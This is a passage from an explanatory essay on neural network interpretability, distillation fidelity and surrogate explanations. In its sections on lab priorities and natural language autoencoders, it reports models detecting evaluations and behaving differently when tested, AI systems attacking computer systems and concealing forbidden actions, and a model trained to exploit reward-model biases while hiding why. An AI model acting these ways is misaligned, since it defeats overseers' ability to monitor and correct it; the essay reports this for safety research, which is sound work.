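The main reply to all these results is that they concern the worst possible networks or functions chosen at random, and that trained networks are neither. Trained networks certainly don't compute random functions. A network with a million 16-bit weights that classifies images of 784 black or white pixels is described by 16 million bits of weights, whereas the table of answers for a random function on those images would need about 10^236 bits. Any function that a network of this size can compute therefore has a far shorter description than a random one. But 16 million bits is the length of several novels, so this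 doesn't show that the network has a readable description.

The first half, that trained networks are easier than the hardest cases, is plausible because the hardness proofs use specially constructed networks, including one that encodes a problem about covering the edges of a graph. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such networks.

Experiments also provide some support, since Goldfeder, Weiss, Huang and their colleagues recovered weights, automata and programs from trained networks. But the networks were all small and their tasks mostly had simple solutions, so these results show only that training sometimes produces a network that is easy to reverse engineer.

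Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite circuit searches that gave inconsistent results or found unfaithful circuits. This evidence is indirect, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. They recommend identifying any such structure so that researchers can design algorithms that use it and have guarantees. Simas's check of the digit classifier is a small example of what this could achieve, though it started with a tree whose structure was already visible.

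The reply is also weaker if someone may have designed the network to resist inspection. Under cryptographic assumptions, a designer can hide a function in a network so that no efficient inspection can find it.

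## What limits the work on large models

Even if trained networks are easier to reverse engineer than the worst cases, a large model probably contains too many circuits for today's researchers to examine. Tech Edition (2025), a technology news site, reports researchers' estimate that a single model could contain millions of circuits. There is no exact count, because the total depends on how finely one divides a model's tasks. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in this area. If each researcher finished one circuit a day and worked 220 days a year, 200 people would need about 23 years to examine even one million circuits.

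That pace is optimistic, because Gao and colleagues' circuits came from small models designed to be easy to read. In an ordinary model, researchers can spend years on a single behaviour. Wang and colleagues published the indirect-object circuit in 2022, and in 2026 other researchers were still finding signs that it combines several mechanisms. Faster methods leave more unexplained. Anthropic's researchers, for example, got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

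Developers also release new models before researchers have finished studying the old ones, and findings about the old models don't necessarily hold for the new ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that it represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it started the next line. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) looked for the same planning in the newer Claude Opus 4.6. In Haiku, replacing the activation at the end of the line with one that represented "mouse" consistently changed the rhyme. In Opus, the same replacement had no effect, and a gentler version of the experiment worked only about half the time. One possible reason is that earlier work had located the important layer in Haiku but not in Opus.

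Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how the models do it. They warn that the gap could widen as models grow.

### Tiny networks that nobody has explained

Size is only one obstacle. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of the recurrent networks in detail. Each reads a list and must give the position of the second-largest number.

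| Length of list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | explained |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less explained |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | not explained |

The smallest network is close to one that ARC's researchers built by hand. After the first number, x1, the two neurons in the handmade version hold

a = ReLU(x1)

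b = ReLU(−x1)

and after the second number, x2, they hold

a′ = ReLU(x2 − a + b)

b′ = ReLU(a − b − x2)

Since a − b always equals x1, a′ is how far x2 exceeds x1, and b′ is how far x1 exceeds x2. The first position gets the score a′ − b′ and the second gets b′ − a′. For the list (3, 5), the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. The trained network's weights balance only approximately, and it makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000, when the two numbers are nearly equal.

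ARC calculated that error rate from the weights, and it requires an explanation to make such a calculation possible. Someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its accuracy by reasoning about its structure, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as good as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as precise as tens of thousands of random tests would have given.

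Full understanding has a stricter definition, which counts the coincidences that an explanation relies on. The explanation of the smallest network required 14 yes-or-no checks on the signs and sizes of weights, four comparisons between coefficients, and two checks that a pair of coefficients match to within one part in 2¹¹. The total is

14 + 4 + 2 × 11 = 40 bits

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and this network plausibly meets that standard. Checking one linear piece at a time, as the researchers did here, wouldn't meet it for a much deeper network, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon take more bits than the weights themselves.

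In the 432-parameter network, the researchers could work out what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if those numbers are all negative), and two others use the largest number with a different recent entry left out. Such values are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 5. A handmade network that computes all ten of these maxima is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden neurons, so the trained network, which has 16, can't be doing exactly the same thing. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the errors from treating small weights as zero grow as the explanation covers more neurons. ARC would regard an estimate of this network's accuracy that matched random testing as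 a major breakthrough.

This standard is demanding, since many researchers would say they partly understood a network if they could describe five of its neurons. The modular-addition network had far more parameters but was easier to explain, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That may be too strong, because a language model has many more neurons and might find the second-largest number by a method that is easier to understand than that of a network with only 16.

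### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that progress had disappointed them, including their own. They list several obstacles:

- Features may overlap across layers as well as within them.
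- Models now write long outputs, use tools and take many turns, which makes the algorithms much more complicated.
- Learned dictionaries still have large reconstruction errors, which show no sign of disappearing.
- Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, so experiments don't give clean results.
- Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

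The team also found it easy to mistake activity for progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and lowered the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier using a few autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

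The team now starts from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. In its leading example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognizing them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represents being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in such experiments it is very hard to rule out that the new behaviour is a side effect of the intervention.

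They don't claim that complete reverse engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. Nanda was blunter in a 2025 interview, which Wiblin summarizes as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

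Much of the reasoning concerns urgency. Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete account. Lindsey reports more success with translating activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

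### Turning activations into text

The leading method of this kind is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a written description takes the place of the list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The activation is the whole residual stream at one token and one layer.
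2. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to that point, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original. It also rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

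If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the description explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance.

This goal doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Some early runs produced gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. They then train the two copies together, with a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. This raises the figure to between 60% and 80%. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most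 of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue for Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

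### How far to trust the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of information that they expected the activations to contain. The descriptions became more informative during joint training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

Claims about what a model represents but never writes down, such as that it is being tested, are harder to check. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged it if the description of any token referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

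The rate also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from representing a test. When they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them. But the rate can't be read as a probability, because flagging a transcript on any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions caught fewer cases than reading the model's output did. A sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test.

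Another experiment tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at a single token. This increased odd answers more than a random change of the same kind did. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward. However, small changes to the prompt affect the behaviour, and it doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

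The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined. All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can read, and nobody has an equivalent way to check claims about the model's internal state.

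The amount of computation required is another limit. After the summary stage, training an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which AI agents often produce. An autoencoder seems to keep working on fine-tuned versions of the same model, which would save some retraining, but the researchers haven't studied this carefully.

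### A state is not a procedure

Even a perfectly accurate description would cover only what the model represents at one token and one layer, not the procedure that produced that state. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers then used an attribution graph to see how that number reached the final answer. The graph showed that the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own.

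The limitation would matter even more in a dispute like the one over the clock and the pizza, because "The sum is 5" could be a true description of an activation in either kind of network. The verbalizer is also a large network whose workings nobody can read, so researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to which words. Its output might even include conclusions that the original model never computed.

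Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes an extension called a *natural language transcoder*, which would describe the computation between one layer and a later one. Even if it works, its descriptions could include steps that the model doesn't take, as ordinary transcoders sometimes do.

### The case for complete accounts

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that the new approach undermines itself. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than using black-box methods, and if researchers judge the results only by practical tasks, they will keep whatever beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post says natural language autoencoders fail at both understanding and practical use, since people can't trace the descriptions to their causes or rely on them for monitoring. It concludes,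 "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." The Russian replies are a reasonable counterexample, because an unreliable description still led the researchers to a cause they could confirm independently.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to demanding a practical payoff within ten years, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. This is a fair point about basic research, but Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and many other long searches failed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply, in effect, that research progresses faster with regular feedback, even if the goal is decades away.

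Some researchers are putting more effort into complete accounts. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director describes "an ambitious bet" on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour. Cammarata, who argues that neurons are already legible, thinks the outlook is much better than the field had feared, partly because AI agents can now test explanations with experiments on a huge scale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

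If AI agents can do the work, a shortage of 23 years' labour no longer prevents it. Tigges and colleagues have already used AI agents to describe neurons, with some success, but the rules that a language model wrote for individual weights mostly failed on new text.

Agents can also carry out a whole investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

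With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed features for single biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connects them. However, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the advantage of having indirectly learned from the same documents. Another one, trained on a later layer, produced no text about reward models. The first autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of biases that the agent found. When the agent could search the text from the model's first stage of training, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

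This shows that an agent can find a motive that someone has planted, but explaining a whole model is much harder. AlgZoo is a better test of whether agents could do that. Its 432-parameter network is small enough for people to examine every neuron, and ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into it, so a lack of labour is probably not why it remains unexplained. AI agents would have to contribute new ideas as well as more hours to explain it. ARC is looking for an algorithm that would use all of a network's structure to estimate its behaviour. People might not be able to read the result, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it.

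## When an extracted model can stand in for the original

An extracted model can be useful even if it is only approximate. People can run it in place of the original, use it to explain the original, or learn from it about the subject the original was trained on. A replacement has to give the right outputs on the inputs it will actually receive, but it can compute them in any way. An explanation also has to be right about why the original produces its outputs, often in cases that nobody has tested. Learning about the subject doesn't require a close match. Even a poor copy of a chess program can suggest a good idea about chess, though someone has to be able to check the idea.

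### Copies made by distillation

Distillation is a popular way to make a copy for everyday use. A "student" network trains on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Students often perform well, but this doesn't mean that they behave like their teachers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often the two chose the same class for new images:

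| Teacher | Student | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | over 99% |
| ResNet-56, a larger network for photographs in 100 classes | ResNet-56 | below 80% |
| Five ResNet-56 networks, averaged | one ResNet-56 | 86% at best |

When teacher and student are both ResNet-56 networks, a perfect copy exists, because the student could have the teacher's own weights, but training doesn't find it. Students' predictions often differed from their teachers' even on their training images. A smaller network, ResNet-20, matched its teacher on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

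Stanton and colleagues then gave the student a head start:

starting weights = λ × teacher's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

The student disagreed with the teacher on many images when λ was 0.25 or below, but agreement rose to nearly 100% at 0.375. This result doesn't help someone who has only the teacher's outputs. Goldfeder and colleagues recovered some networks' weights from outputs alone, but their method doesn't work on every network.

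An agreement figure also needs a baseline. Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated, because both are right at least that often. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students on the answers of a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the 86% agreement may therefore reflect only that both networks are good at the task.

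A student can even be more accurate than its teacher, as some of the ResNet-56 students were, but only by disagreeing with it. Such a student is better for people who just want correct answers, but less suitable if a regulator has approved the teacher or engineers have built other software around the teacher's quirks.

Newer students also don't copy their teachers exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that agreement was always below 100%, although students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers 30 pairs of teachers and students that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Compared with training the same student without a teacher, distillation brought the student's predicted probabilities closer to the teacher's in every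 pair and reduced the KL divergence between them by more than half on average. When the teacher was most confident, the students agreed with it with or without distillation. On some other jets, the student did better without a teacher, and distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes.

Fidelity is hard to measure for language models because two answers can have the same meaning but different wording. *EGAD* (2026) reports a fidelity score of 76.5 for a student with 760 million parameters, but this score is Google's Gemini's rating of how similar the answers are in meaning. Answers can be similar in meaning and still differ in an important detail, as "take two tablets" and "take three tablets" do.

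An extracted model can score well on average and still lose a particular property of the original. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites evidence that a student model can keep its teacher's accuracy but lose the teacher's structured patterns of reasoning. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that compression can alter a model's fairness and social biases in ways that standard scores don't show. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat distillation as lossy and report the losses that matter for the intended use.

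### How small errors add up

A copy can agree with the original at almost every step and still produce different results over a whole task. A language model that writes 100 tokens makes 100 choices in a row. If the copy agrees with the original on 99% of them, and the errors are independent, the chance that the two outputs are identical is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

For the outputs to be identical 99% of the time, the two would have to agree on about 99.99% of steps.

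Without the assumption of independence, the agreement rate per step gives little information about how many whole outputs will match. With 99% agreement per step, every output could contain exactly one disagreement, in which case none would match. All the disagreements could also fall in one output out of 100, and the other 99 would match perfectly.

The copy also has to continue from the results of its own earlier actions, so one disagreement can lead it into situations that the original would have avoided. This may explain the gap between two of the cart-pole trees from Bastani and colleagues. The tree extracted with new queries matched the original's actions only three percentage points more often than the CART tree did. But when controlling the cart, it earned a reward of 190, compared with 35.6 for the CART tree and 200 for the original.

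Testing can limit the risk but not remove it. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen inputs reveal no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. (A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests.) Over 100 independent steps, a rate of 0.1% would still make about one output in ten differ. It is safer to test whole outputs. If 300 randomly chosen outputs all match, the rate of differing outputs is below about 1% with the same confidence, however the errors within an output are related.

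These limits hold only for inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the copy is always wrong on one rare kind of input, which makes up 0.02% of the cases the testers draw from. There is a 55% chance that 3,000 tests won't include any inputs of that kind. If that kind later makes up 10% of inputs, the copy will be wrong on at least 10% of all inputs, a hundred times the rate the tests seemed to rule out.

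### Curve detectors written by hand

A distilled student gets its weights from training, so people can make one without understanding the teacher. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) instead worked out how ten neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at different orientations, then wrote the weights for a new version themselves. They used a small Python program to fill in the weights of an artificial network with hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

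The handmade network builds up curves in stages, as InceptionV1 does. It combines simple edge filters into rough lines, then into clearer lines and early curves, and finally into curve detectors. At each stage, many neurons are rotated copies of one another, so one rule describes a whole family. This cuts what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

The handmade neurons respond to artificial curves of various radii and orientations roughly as the natural ones do. The researchers set the weights from their account of how the neurons work, not by training on the natural neurons' outputs, so this similarity is good evidence that they understood the main mechanism.

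Results on artificial curves aren't enough to show that the handmade neurons could replace the natural ones in a working classifier. *Curve Detectors* points out that artificial curves are convenient for testing because they are simple to generate, but a classifier has to deal with photographs, and the handmade neurons are less robust to colour and texture than the originals. A direct test would be to insert them into InceptionV1 and count how many photographs it then classifies differently. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found more curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill gaps in the original set, so a full replacement would need to cover those too.

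### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before they try to interpret them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested how well the models predicted closing brackets. The right type is that of the most recent bracket still open, which the second layer's attention head locates by comparing a list of numbers from the current position (the "query") with one from each position it might attend to (the "key"). To simplify the network, Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions along which the queries and keys vary most.

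With only four directions left, the simplified network matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from the original's. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

The strongest directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Suppose one direction has the value 10 at odd depths and −10 at even ones, while a second has the value 1 or −1 and separates depth 3 from depth 5. If each value is equally common, dropping the second direction keeps 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but the network can then no longer tell depth 3 from depth 5.

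A different simplification forced the attention head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements of brackets. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model was slightly more accurate, so an explanation based on the simplified model would miss some of the original's mistakes.

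Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so testing on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always reveal a bad simplification.

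Using more varied data to choose the directions might help, though a weak direction could still be important in rare cases. The models were also small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger discrepancies.

### How an unfair model can look fair

An extracted model offered as an explanation of the original is often called a *surrogate*. A surrogate can leave out a bias in the original because the bias is small. Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the inputs, and extracted a decision tree from each. Seven of the trees used gender. For the corresponding forests, changing the gender label shifted the predicted grade by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. The other three trees didn't use gender, but changing the label still shifted their forests'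 predictions by 0.11 to 0.32 points.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose income is high enough, except people from one district, whom it always refuses. Of 1,000 applicants, 40 live in the district, and 25 of those have a high enough income. The surrogate "approve if income is high enough" matches the model's decision for 975 applicants, a fidelity of 97.5%. But it leaves out the district, and the 25 applicants it gets wrong are the ones the model treats unfairly. Within the district, its fidelity is only 37.5%.

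The same model can yield different trees, as the diabetes forest did, so a dishonest lender could extract many and publish one that doesn't mention the district. Researchers call this *fairwashing*.

Anyone who can query the original can test it directly by changing the district and seeing whether the answer changes. But this test misses indirect prejudice. If the model never receives the district but can infer it from other inputs, there is no district label to change.

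### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. Rudin warns that trying to explain opaque models afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. One reason to agree is that people can use a readable model instead of the original if the two give the same output on every input. Where the outputs differ, the readable model will mislead some of the people affected, who may have no way of knowing.

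*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly questions whether black-box models are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and says that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative. Its definition of a black box also includes simple models that their owners keep secret. One of its examples is a proprietary model that Google used in place of the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index during the 2018 California wildfires. Reverse engineering might reveal what such a model does, but the owner could more easily publish the model.

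Bastani and colleagues had already proposed a different approach in 2017, which is to look for faults in the extracted tree but deploy the original, so that no accuracy is lost. They give several examples of what this can reveal:

- Random forests that predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months had mistakenly received the time until it returned as an input. This input appeared in all ten extracted trees and was the top question in six.
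- Half of the neural networks trained to identify the origin of wines performed badly. The trees extracted from them nearly always used chloride content, and the trees from the good networks never did.
- The trees for student grades helped to identify who was most affected by gender. In five of the seven trees that included it, these were students with low marks in another class.

An extracted tree can point to a fault that someone can then confirm in the original, but a tree with no visible faults doesn't show that the original has none. Bastani and colleagues reason that any fault in the original should show up in a good enough tree, though they acknowledge that their method can't guarantee fairness. The three trees that left out gender are a reason not to rely on that argument.

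The case for keeping the original also depends on how much accuracy it adds. On the breast cancer data, the forest had an F1 score of 0.966 and the extracted tree scored 0.942. On the wine data, the scores were 0.981 and 0.925. For small tables of measurements like these, using a readable model loses a modest amount of accuracy, and a model designed to be readable from the start might lose less. Rudin's argument for readable models is strongest here. It is much harder to apply to language models, because readable ones such as Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers take far more compute to train and run.

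Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, proposes systems that would write what they learn as source code from the start. Juliano had no working version and expected the first programs to be full of functions with meaningless names. Juliano concedes that such code would be "just another type of opaque model". MIPS and the RASP decompiler have since produced readable programs for narrow tasks, but they extract them from ordinary trained networks.

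### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero uses a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to look ahead through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation that the search preferred with others that it considered worse. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

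v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at each step, where z is the list of activations for a position and v · z measures how far it points along v. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions with few nonzero entries, to keep each concept as simple as possible.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them:

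1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, then tested how often it chose the final version's move in new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They checked whether patterns of activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

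Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both the second and third steps.

Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
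|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can drive it away, then retreats it. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which looks more natural. But the detour draws the pawn forward and exposes the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster matched AlphaZero on none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and on two of four afterwards. The training seems not to have conveyed another concept, gaining space by giving up a pawn. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for that concept before the training but missed it in a later one.

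The results are encouraging, but the experiment had only four players. They all had the same kind of training, so we can't tell whether practising on any set of AlphaZero's games would have helped as much. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and although agreeing with it is probably good for a player's chess, the scores don't show that the players would win more games. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

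The players inferred the concepts from examples without anyone having to put them into words, so what they learned may not be what the extracted directions represent. This hardly matters if their chess improves. In medicine, learning this way could be dangerous. A doctor who learned from the pneumonia model that asthma lowers the risk of death would have learned something false, and a more faithful copy of the model would have led to the same mistake.

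### When each use is justified

An extracted model can reasonably replace the original if its complete outputs match the original's on inputs from the setting where people will use it, and if any remaining mismatches would do little harm. Tests also have to cover every property that people rely on, such as fairness or the refusal of dangerous requests. Because inputs change over time, developers should keep the original and regularly compare the two on new cases. If people need only good answers, the extracted model doesn't have to match the original, but someone must then test it as a new model.

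An extracted model can explain the original on the kinds of input where researchers have measured its fidelity. They need to measure fidelity separately for small groups, because an average would hide differences between them. If the explanation names a cause, such as an input or an internal step, researchers also need to change that cause in the original and confirm that the effect is as predicted. For an explanation of why a lender refused a particular person, they need to run this test on that person's application.

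Learning from an extracted model makes sense when people can test the ideas they take from it without relying on that model or the original, for instance by trying them in games against strong opponents or running an experiment. Until an idea has been tested this way, it is only a hypothesis, and a doctor shouldn't treat patients based on it.
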